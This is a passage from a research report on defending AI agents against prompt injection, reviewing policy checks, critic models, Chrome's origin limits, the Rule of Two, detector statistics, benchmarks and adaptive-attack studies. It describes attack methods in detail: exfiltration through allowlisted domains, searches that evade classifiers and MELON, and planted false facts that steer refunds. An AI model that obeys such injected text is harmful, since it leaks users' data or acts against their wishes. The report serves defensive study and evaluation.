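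A model-written policy can be wrong because the model misjudges what the user wants or what a workplace considers normal. It can also contain ordinary programming errors. In the example with Alice, the printed rule checks that the recipient's address contains the company's domain, not that it ends with it, so the rule would accept some addresses outside the company. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest replacing such text patterns with a simpler language for conditions. The reason that accompanies each rule helps a person spot mistakes only if they compare the two.

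Keeping untrusted text away from the model protects the policy, but the model then lacks information it needs when the task depends on what an email says. CaMeL's planner has the same limitation. Context that is supposed to be safe could also carry an attack, since an email address can be long enough to contain an instruction.

Progent deals with missing information by letting the model read tool results when it updates the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that an injection in those results may then loosen the policy. Shi and colleagues tested this with injections that asked for extra permissions, again approving every expansion, and found only a marginal rise in successful attacks. The solver would expose such a change, but it can't determine whether the user's task needs the new permission, so someone still has to decide that.

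### Asking a model whether the action fits

An operator can also have a language model judge each call as it comes up, without a written policy. This approximates the action-alignment test from Siu and colleagues. The judge should compare each action with the user's original request, not with the supplier's renewal, because mailing the contract does serve the renewal.

The operator then has to decide what else to include in the judge's input. Including the supplier's email gives the judge more facts, but an injection in the email may influence the judge too.

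*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes how Google's Chrome browser checks the actions its Gemini model takes on websites. A separate Gemini model, the *User Alignment Critic*, judges each action after the main model has planned it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, with no unfiltered text from the page, and can veto any action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal. After a veto, the main model plans again, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user.

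Chrome also limits which sites a task may touch. Browsers already isolate websites from each other by *origin*, which is roughly the site that a page comes from. An agent works across sites and is logged in to many of them, so a compromised agent could carry data from one to another. Chrome's design therefore gives each session two lists:

- The agent may read content from *read-only* origins. If an advertisement embedded in a page comes from an origin that isn't on a list, the model never receives it.
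- The agent may also click and type on *read-writable* origins.

Before the agent can visit a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant to the task. A fixed rule also limits addresses the model writes itself to known, public ones, which blocks the leak through web addresses described above. The first release was simpler and tracked only the read-writable list.

Suppose a user asks for a T-shirt, and a review on the shop's page tells the agent to transfer money from the user's bank. The check on new sites should refuse the bank's site because it is unrelated to buying a T-shirt. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking site, signs in with a saved password or completes a purchase. But if the review only steers the agent to a worse T-shirt in the same shop, the shop's origin is already on the list, and the critic would receive a proposal to add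 a T-shirt to the cart, as the user asked.

Parker gives no attack success rates, so it is hard to tell how well the critic works. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, auto mode decides on actions in place of the user. According to Willison, it would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where human reviewers caught 13.6%. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. The models may have resisted many of these attempts themselves, so the result doesn't measure the check alone.

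Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but doubts that any version could stop one kind of attack. For example, a software package's instructions might tell the agent to download files with a helper program before running the tests. Programmers often do this, and the command fits the task, but the helper program could steal data.

### Limits set before the agent runs

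An operator can avoid some of these judgements by never giving an agent a dangerous combination of abilities. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The manager's assistant has all three, because it can open company files, read suppliers' mail and send mail. If it lacked any one of them, the supplier couldn't obtain the contract through it.

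Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a rule for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Property C is broader than Willison's third ability, so the rule also covers an injection that deletes files without stealing anything.

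For the manager's summary, the operator could keep A and B and disable everything in C, since the task only requires reading. The contract then stays in the company however persuasive the email is. The email could still cause the summary to omit the late deliveries, because that requires only A. Meta's example is an assistant that reads mail from various senders, looks through the inbox for context and sends replies, and it needs all three properties to be of much use.

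The ability to communicate is usually the easiest to remove, but removing it completely is harder than it looks. Willison collects several cases in which a list of approved destinations failed:

- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only certain domains, and one of these was Anthropic's own. Researchers got the agent to upload the user's files there, into an account that the attacker controlled.
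- Salesforce's agent could load images from a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it themselves and received customers' data.
- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Opening such an email could load outside images, and the requests for them leaked data.

In each case, the destination passed the check because it was on the list. A rule that compares addresses works only if the operator knows everything that can happen to data sent to a permitted address.

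Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI began rolling out for ChatGPT in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests without relying on a model's judgement. OpenAI says injections can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. Because the mode makes ChatGPT less useful, OpenAI recommends it mainly for people at higher risk.

### Injection and authorisation as one problem

Surapani and colleagues argue that defending against injection and enforcing authorisation are the same problem, because an injected email turns the agent into a confused deputy. Filtering out suspicious emails doesn't fix the underlying problem if the agent's authority remains unlimited. Limiting that authority fixes only part of it unless the check also considers what influenced the agent, because some harmful calls are ones the user might well have wanted.

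Opening a confidential file may be fine, and so may sending an email, but doing one after the other may not be, which is a good reason not to judge each call by itself. Conseca can't express a rule against such a sequence because it checks each action without regard to earlier ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of an agent that may send an email but shouldn't flood someone's inbox, and they note that rules about whole sequences are hard to write because there are so many possible sequences.

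Surapani and colleagues propose a simpler rule based on the order of an agent's actions. Once the agent has read untrusted content, it should lose its standing permission to change or send things for the rest of the session, and each such call should need fresh authorisation. They would also use provenance labels to make the check stricter when an argument comes from an outside source. The rule resembles the Rule of Two, except that the agent keeps all its abilities until it reads something from outside.

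The assistant could then send mail freely in the morning, but would need authorisation again once it had opened the suppliers' messages. The manager would be asked whether to mail the contract, and told that the request came from the supplier's email. The manager would also be asked about every ordinary reply to a supplier, which could mean dozens of questions a day.

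## How are detectors tested, and how far can their scores be trusted?

A detector that stops the contract request isn't much use if it also stops dozens of ordinary emails a day. Tests therefore have to count false alarms as well as missed attacks. Researchers mostly report these measures:

- The *detection rate* is the share of malicious items that a detector flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that it flags.
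- The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's intended effect occurs.
- *Benign task success* is the share of attack-free runs in which the deployment completes the user's task.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked runs in which the deployment completes the user's task.

Detection and false positive rates describe the detector alone. The other measures describe the whole deployment, so a low attack success rate may be due to the agent's model rather than the detector. It may also mean that the agent gives up whenever something looks suspicious, which stops both the attack and the user's task.

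Utility under attack can also mislead, because an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In *PIPETTE*, a November 2026 paper on training agents to resist injections, He, Wang and colleagues tested one model that completed the user's task in 92.5% of attacked runs. The attack also succeeded in 30% of those runs.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the items an assistant reads is malicious, and that a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million items, it would flag these:

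| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts are real, which is 0.94%. In general, if π is the share of items that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

share of alerts that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only five real alerts. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alerts to be real.

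A second detector that checks only the flagged items could achieve this in principle. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 47% of the remaining alerts would be real. But two classifiers trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes, for example on harmless sentences that contain the word "ignore".

False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads n harmless items, the chance of at least one false alarm is

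1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector has a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that it interrupts a task with 100 clean items at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. PromptArmor, the language-model screen described earlier, flagged 0.56% of clean tool results in its developers' tests. At that rate, it would interrupt about 43% of these tasks. To interrupt only 5%, a detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

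This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If they cluster, for instance because one supplier's standard footer always sets off the detector, they will interrupt fewer tasks but will interrupt those tasks repeatedly.

An attacker who can keep trying is also more likely to succeed. If a detector misses 5% of attacks at random, someone who sends ten different emails has a 40% chance of getting at least one past it.

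### How common are injections on the web?

The figure of 1 in 10,000 was only an assumption, and the true rate varies between deployments. The public web is the easiest place to measure it. In a 2026 study, Google searched Common Crawl, an archive of mostly static web pages whose monthly snapshots contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. The search had three stages:

1. A program looked for common injection phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions or sentences addressed to any AI reading the page.
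2. Gemini judged the intent of each match and whether it fitted the rest of the page.
3. People reviewed the results.

Most of the initial matches were harmless, because research papers, security articles and teaching material quote injections to discuss them. The real injections included pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions for AI agents to keep away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google thinks most were experiments or pranks by individual site owners. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no absolute numbers, so it is hard to know how much the increase matters.

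Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases and found 27,860 matches. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. These pages came from 285 hosts.

At that rate, the detector in the example above would raise about 1,300 alerts for every real injection, and few of the real injections would be dangerous. Khodayari and colleagues added injections from two other sources, for a total of 15,387, and found only 13 designed to obtain confidential information. Many more were instructions for scrapers to output nonsense or not to reuse the site's content. When the researchers showed such pages to 13 models, the models followed the injection in at most 8% of trials, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its original structure.

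Both studies searched for known phrases, so they could only find injections that contain them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections tried to override the model's task, but many of the phrases they searched for were override phrases. A page with a polite request like the supplier's would not have matched. The studies therefore give a minimum for crude injections on public pages. They don't show how common injections are in company email, where an attacker may target a particular victim.

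### The main benchmarks

Real attacks are rare, so researchers test detectors on benchmarks, which are prepared sets of tasks and attacks. The table lists the benchmarks most relevant to this report.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Where the attacks come from |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Office work, banking, travel booking and Slack, all simulated | Fixed templates combined with a list of attacker's goals |
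| LLMail-Inject | Handles mail in a simulated email assistant | 208,095 different texts from a public contest |
| WASP | Uses websites through a browser | Simple injections written by people |
| IPI Arena | Calls tools, writes code and operates a computer, in 41 scenarios | A public red-teaming competition |
| LivePI | Works on a real machine with real test accounts | 169 cases built from 12 attack techniques |
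| AgentDyn | Carries out tasks that require helpful instructions from third parties | Injections placed alongside those helpful instructions |

AgentDojo is the most widely used benchmark, and several results in earlier sections come from it. Its fixed attacks are now too weak to test a detector well on their own. In tests from 2025, its standard attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so any detector added to that agent would have scored a 0% attack success rate, whether or not it worked.

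The LLMail-Inject attacks are more varied, but contestants adapted them to the contest's own defences. Researchers who replay them against a new detector are therefore not testing it against attacks adapted to it.

AgentDyn corrects a different weakness by penalising defences, such as CaMeL and the two text filters discussed earlier, that stop an agent from following helpful instructions. This difference between benchmarks also limits what some good results show. He and colleagues report that their training preserved benign task success, but they trained on AgentDyn's tasks and measured success on AgentDojo.

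In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested attacks in more realistic conditions. They ran OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, on a rented server with working email, chat accounts and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The attacker's goals included forwarding a summary of the user's inbox, switching off the firewall and transferring money. A language model judged each run, and the researchers also checked whether the email had been sent or the money had been transferred.

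| Where the injection was | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
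| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Group-chat attacks always worked because OpenClaw passed messages from anyone in the group to the model as if the user had written them. This was a fault in the software around the model, and a benchmark with a simulated chat might have missed it.

The totals depend heavily on how many cases of each kind the benchmark contains. Claude Opus 4.6 failed 18 cases, 15 of which were group chats. Without those, its attack success rate would have been 1.9%, against 22.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The separate rows for each kind of case are more useful to an operator whose agent never joins group chats.

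### Combinations that nobody tests

A benchmark can be very large and still test few kinds of attack. Chang and colleagues applied their nine dimensions to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject, WASP and IPI Arena. LLMail-Inject has 208,095 texts but only four scenarios, which fix the attacker's goal and the intended effect.

Most benchmarks focus on attacks that use a single piece of readable text, visible to the user, that applies unconditionally and leaves nothing in the agent's memory. Hidden, conditional, fragmented and memory-changing attacks appear mainly in specialised benchmarks. For example, Trojan Hippo plants instructions in an agent's memory, where they stay inactive until the user raises a certain subject, and StepJack splits an attack across several pieces of content.

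Specialised benchmarks cover these properties one at a time, but attackers can combine them. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, each with four combinations of categories, which gives the 144 combinations mentioned earlier. The nine benchmarks leave 19 of these (13.2%) untested, including 15 of the 36 (41.7%) in which both categories are relatively uncommon.

Even this count overstates coverage, because one example in any benchmark is enough for a combination to count as covered, and the count covers only two of an attack's nine properties at a time. All nine together allow 512 combinations. Nobody needs to test every one, since a deployment without memory can ignore half of them, but a detector's score on an existing benchmark is weak evidence of how well it detects attacks that combine several uncommon properties.

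### The Attacker Moves Second

A more serious problem is that benchmark attacks don't respond to the detector. A real attacker who fails can rewrite the email and send it again. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates close to zero.

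The defences were of four kinds:

- Three added instructions to the prompt. *Spotlighting* marks which text to trust, *prompt sandwiching* repeats the user's request after the outside data, and RPO adds wording found by an optimisation program.
- Three trained the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign.
- Four were classifiers that screen text: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
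- DataSentinel and MELON relied on a hidden test, either a secret string or a second run with the user's task masked.

RPO and Circuit Breakers were designed against jailbreaks, and the other ten against injections.

All the attacks followed the same cycle. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how well each works against the defended system, selects the best and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues carried out this cycle in four ways:

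- *Gradient methods* use the model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The researchers found these unreliable for language models and used them only on RPO.
- *Reinforcement learning* trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for those that work.
- *Search* keeps a varied pool of promising attacks and has a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite them. Another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10, so the search can tell when it is getting closer.
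- *Human red-teaming* has people write the attacks by hand.

The search could make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. The table covers the defences that the researchers added to ordinary models. The figures for benign task success and the standard attack come from tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Benign task success | Standard AgentDojo attack | Search against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search against GPT-5 Mini |
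|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

On Gemini, at least 90% of the attacks got past three of the four classifiers. PIGuard let the fewest through, 71%, but with it in place the agent completed only about half as many benign tasks. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. One presented deleting a file as a company rule for rescheduling meetings. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paired emails exposed the same weakness, but here an automated search found it without being directed at it.

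To test DataSentinel, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to make a model do spam detection when the user wanted sentiment analysis, and the reverse. The attacker learned to describe its own task as one that used the user's task as a clue. The detecting model still repeated its secret string, so DataSentinel missed the injection, and the application did the attacker's task about as accurately as it would have without a defence.

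The search succeeded against MELON in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B without any information about how MELON works. When given a full description, it soon found conditional instructions that did not apply when a model was only summarising the text, and its success rate rose to 95%. Chang and colleagues later predicted the same weakness from their taxonomy.

Training models to resist injections did no better. Meta SecAlign's developers reported that it allowed 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks. It allowed 96% of the attacks found by the search. The attacks on StruQ worked in every case the researchers tried.

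### What people found

More than 500 people also attacked agents in AgentDojo scenarios, competing for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch each agent's reasoning and tool calls as it responded, but weren't told which defence it had, if any. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%.

This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Individual people scored closer to the search. Of the three who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

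The competition also shows how much a score depends on whether one counts submissions or scenarios. In one scenario with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. MELON stopped nearly every submission but still failed the scenario, because at least one succeeded. Counting submissions is more relevant to an operator worried about casual attempts, and counting scenarios to one guarding something that a determined attacker wants.

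Success rates per submission are also unreliable. In another scenario, with Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, 12.8% of submissions succeeded without Protect AI's classifier and 32.5% succeeded with it. The classifier is unlikely to have helped attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted attacks that worked.

### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues gave their search access to the classifiers' confidence scores and the agent's actions, which is more information than many real attackers would have. For example, a stranger who emails the manager's assistant sees at most a reply. But Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all free to download, so an attacker can test attacks on a copy.

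The defences also made attacks somewhat harder. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. The extra attempts may deter someone who sends the same email to thousands of companies, but they are little protection against someone who wants one particular contract.

The study provides no evidence against defences such as CaMeL. Nasr and colleagues did not test them because injected text can't affect a plan made in advance, so most of the attacks would have failed automatically.

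### Defences tested since

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that many defences first described as effective later proved to have limited robustness. Developers of newer systems have begun to include adaptive attacks in their own tests. The adaptive attacks against ARGUS and DRIFT, described earlier, rarely succeeded. These results are encouraging, but a team attacking its own system may not try as hard as an outsider, and neither test resembled a search with hundreds of attempts per case.

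He and colleagues ran such searches against models trained to resist injections. Their own method, PIPETTE, teaches an agent to look for instructions in outside data and to check that each action serves the user's task. They used a tree search and a genetic search similar to the one above, with about 250 attempts on each of 40 AgentDojo cases.

| Model | Training against injections | Tree search | Genetic search |
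|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's instruction hierarchy | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

PIPETTE did better than the alternatives on every model, but the attackers were much weaker than in the earlier test by Nasr and colleagues. That test used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the attacks, while this one used a model with 4 billion parameters and gave it no instructions about the defence. Meta SecAlign allowed 12.5% of attacks here and 96% in the earlier test. The earlier test used a larger version of Meta SecAlign, which accounts for some of the gap, but the attacker's strength probably matters too. How PIPETTE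 would perform against a stronger attacker is unknown.

The test also has only 40 cases. An attack with a 7% chance of success would still fail all 40 times about 5% of the time, so a result of 0% doesn't rule out a true rate of 7%. However, these cases were harder than average to defend. The researchers chose them because simple attacks had already worked there on an undefended model (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*).

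### Thousands of attacks, a few tricks

Developers often generate attacks automatically to test and train defences. He and colleagues found that a large collection of successful attacks may repeat the same few tricks, so its size doesn't guarantee a thorough test.

Researchers ran two attack generators trained by reinforcement learning, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They then trained one copy of the model on each collection of attacks and tested both copies on three kinds of attack absent from both collections.

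The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective of the three attacks succeeded against it in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's attacks.

The larger collection also gave the worse result in three of the four combinations of model and training method. Each test had 40 cases. The gap just described is 19 successes against 11, but the gap in each of the other three combinations was only one or two cases. The evidence that more attacks can produce a weaker defence therefore comes mainly from one comparison.

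There is better evidence for the explanation, which is that the generators repeat themselves. He and colleagues tested this as follows:

1. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. One trick, for example, is to claim that the user's task is already finished.
2. A program reduces these descriptions to a short list of basic tricks, so that an attack can count as a combination of several.
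3. Another model rates how well the list explains attacks from a different source, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1.

If a generator keeps finding new tricks, the rating should rise as its collection of attacks grows. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on one model and 0.35 on another. PISmith's stopped improving after the first two of nine stages. Both generators have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already noticed that their generator satisfied this mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of most earlier attack generators, which are designed to produce successful attacks but not varied ones.

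He and colleagues then rewarded a generator for successful attacks that the existing list could not explain. The generator's variety rating reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and models trained on its attacks had the lowest attack success rates in all four combinations. The ratings are only a rough measure of variety because they come from language models and one outside set of attacks that imitate the markers separating messages in a chat.

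The same problem affects detection rates. If nine-tenths of a test set uses one trick, a detector can score 90% by recognising only that trick. Attacks on the web are also repetitive, and Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of those they collected. Reporting a separate detection rate for each trick would be much more informative than reporting a single average over thousands of texts.

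### The laboratories' own results

AI companies publish injection results in the system cards that accompany new models, but these figures mean little without the number of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes the Gray Swan estimate quoted earlier, an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 0.6% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 45%.

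Real attempts aren't like that. A few scenarios may be easy to break and the rest nearly impossible, in which case further attempts would add little risk. Or an attacker might learn from each failure, and the risk would rise faster. The 2.0% reported for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts has the same limitation. Neither figure shows what would happen after the 800 attempts that Nasr and colleagues allowed.

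According to Zhao and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes results on a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. The benchmark grew out of a competition with 1.8 million submitted attacks. Most of it is private, which keeps developers from training on it but also prevents outsiders from checking which attacks it contains. The card also covers adaptive attacks on the models as they write code, operate a computer and use a browser.

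OpenAI also trains its models against an automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to *PISmith* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, which was trained this way, failed several times less often than its predecessor on OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, with no measurable loss of general ability. Nasr and colleagues recommend this kind of training, in which attacks keep adapting as the model improves. But if the attacker in training resembles the one in the test, the score may overstate how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks.

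Scores also depend on whether the test covers the model alone or the model with its safeguards. In the evaluation where none of 720 injections succeeded, the Claude models were running with auto mode's check on their actions. In LivePI, GPT-5.3-Codex allowed 27.2% of attacks on its own, but none with a filter for suspicious text and a policy check on tool calls.

Zhao and colleagues wrote some of the policy's rules for the resources that their own attacks targeted, so the 0% doesn't predict how the safeguards would handle other attacks. They also ran the safeguards on 123 harmless tasks, where the safeguards blocked one tool call and sent eight to a person for review. Those nine calls were 1% of the 899 made, but if each came from a different task, the safeguards interrupted about 7% of the tasks.

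## Which attacks pass every check, and can that be avoided?

The supplier's request for the contract fails several of the checks described so far because it needs a tool call that the manager's task doesn't include. The email that keeps late deliveries out of the summary passes nearly all of them. In attacks like this email, the agent carries on with its task but gets it wrong. Most benchmarks contain few such attacks, but Zhang and colleagues built one that contains only these.

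### Ninety tampered tasks

The benchmark has 90 cases in three simulated workplaces. In 28 cases the agent is a company's office assistant, in 31 it helps maintain an open-source software project, and in 31 it settles disputes in an online marketplace. The attacker always has an ordinary role, such as vendor, code contributor or buyer. Attackers can write only in their own documents and messages, must do so before the agent starts, and don't know exactly what the user will ask. In 52 cases the harm is a wrong choice or value in a tool call, such as an amount, a recipient or a level of access. In the other 38 the harm is in text the agent writes, such as an email.

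Within each case, the harmful outcome stays the same and the reason given for it changes. The researchers started from a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, in which an agent acts on its beliefs about things such as its goal, the rules and the state of the world. Each of the six kinds of attack, which the researchers call *influence primitives*, tries to corrupt one of these beliefs.

The table illustrates them with the inflated refund, where the order record authorises $899.99 and the buyer wants $1,074.99. The percentages are attack success rates averaged over all cases and models, first with no defence and then with DRIFT's injection isolator, which masks text that conflicts with the user's request.

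| Belief under attack | What the buyer's evidence contains | No defence | DRIFT's isolator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | An order to refund $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Decision rule | A false policy that damaged-item refunds include the $175 repair | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences | A false warning that a smaller refund will lead the buyer's bank to reverse the payment | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| Available actions | A false claim that the system can't process a smaller refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
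| Meaning of an observation | A false claim that the $899.99 on display leaves out a repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| State of the world | A false claim that the authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Several at once | A combination of these | 21.8% | 14.0% |

The researchers ran 1,343 attacks against a single belief and 90 combined attacks on all five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without a defence, the attack success rate ranged from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

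With no defence, only false rules were clearly more effective than direct orders. The other differences in that column could be due to the particular cases chosen. With the isolator, false claims about observations and about the state of the world were clearly more effective than direct orders.

In one dispute, the seller of a used camera wants the agent to deny a refund. The buyer has measured 8.2 frames per second against an advertised 20, and the platform's policy treats such measurements as objective evidence. A direct order to deny the refund worked on none of the five models, but an invented report saying the manufacturer's service centre had found nothing wrong with the camera worked on three.

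### What seven defences achieved

The researchers tested seven defences, counting DRIFT's isolator alone and the full DRIFT system separately:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Benign task success | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% | 83.7% |
| Spotlighting | 15.6% | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 10.4% | 98.5% | 89.4% |
| DRIFT's isolator | 6.6% | 98.0% | 93.3% |
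| Full DRIFT | 7.0% | 88.9% | 83.4% |
| Progent | 15.4% | 74.9% | 65.0% |
| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% | 69.8% |

Few operators would run all of these defences together, so an attack doesn't have to get past all of them at once. Every defence that left the agent able to do most of its work let through at least 6.6% of the attacks.

The averages also understate the risk from an attacker who can try several stories. Each case had up to 18 attacks on single beliefs. For the average model, at least one of them succeeded in 51 of the 90 cases with no defence, and in 32 with DRIFT's isolator.

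### Why false facts survive content removal

DRIFT's isolator looks for instructions that conflict with what the user asked. An order to pay a particular amount is easy to recognise as such an instruction, but a claim about what the displayed total includes is not an instruction and is relevant to the dispute the user wants resolved. In a closer analysis of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the isolator completely removed 78% to 85% of the orders, but only 26% to 34% of the false claims about observations and the state of the world.

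Claims that the isolator left in place were about as persuasive as claims made without a defence. GLM-5 acted on 14.4% of them, compared with 10.7% without the isolator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on 10.7% with the isolator and 13.3% without it.

The researchers also checked whether wording alone explained the difference. They had a model rewrite the attacks to evade a separate detector, which saw the email or document but not the user's request. The share of orders that this detector caught fell from 98.9% to 74.3%, and the share of false claims about the state of the world fell from 66.3% to 31.9%, so it still caught orders more often. Rewriting did not make the false claims more successful against DRIFT's isolator, where their success rate fell from 12.2% to 9.8%.

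An agent can also resist a false claim without noticing an attack. When GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly considered and rejected the planted text, they nearly always cited the record or policy that the user had named. They were most likely to call the text manipulative when it gave an order, and least likely when it misstated the facts. In 61.5% of GLM-5's runs, the model neither mentioned the text nor acted on it. The refund was correct in those runs, but an operator who relied on the agent's warnings wouldn't know that a buyer had tried to inflate it.

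### Why tool rules block few tampered calls

Full DRIFT and Progent check each call against a plan or policy based on the user's request. In the refund case, the user wants the agent to use the refund tool, so the plan or policy allows it. The request doesn't include the right amount, so the agent has to look it up. A rule written in advance can require the amount to be a number without specifying which one.

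Across the same two models, full DRIFT blocked 3 of the 57 tampered calls the models themselves made, and Progent blocked 8 of 116. Every block came from a check on an argument, and none came from a check on the choice of tool.

Progent's overall attack success rate was too close to the undefended rate to show a clear benefit, and its rules blocked a lot of legitimate work. In the office cases, agents with Progent completed only 43.6% of attack-free tasks. DRIFT's planning layer also added nothing here, since the isolator alone had a slightly lower attack success rate and completed more tasks.

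This is consistent with both systems' good results on AgentDojo, where most attacks require a tool call that the user's task doesn't. Zhang and colleagues chose attacks that use expected tools, so their results show what such rules fail to cover, but not how often real attackers would exploit the gap.

### How to read CaMeL's result

CaMeL was the only defence that worked about equally well against all six kinds of attack. It requires important arguments, such as an amount or a recipient, to come from trusted data, so it makes no difference how convincing the buyer's story is. But it completed only 13.3% of attack-free tasks, and only 5.8% in the marketplace.

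That figure partly reflects choices the researchers made for this test. CaMeL doesn't come with policies for a refund desk, so they wrote their own and decided which fields in each tool's output to trust. A stricter label than necessary would block legitimate calls. Other tasks may have failed because CaMeL's planner has to write its program before seeing any data. The researchers don't break down the failures, and they caution that the results describe their adaptations and not necessarily the original systems. In the AgentDojo re-runs described earlier, CaMeL completed a much larger share of its tasks.

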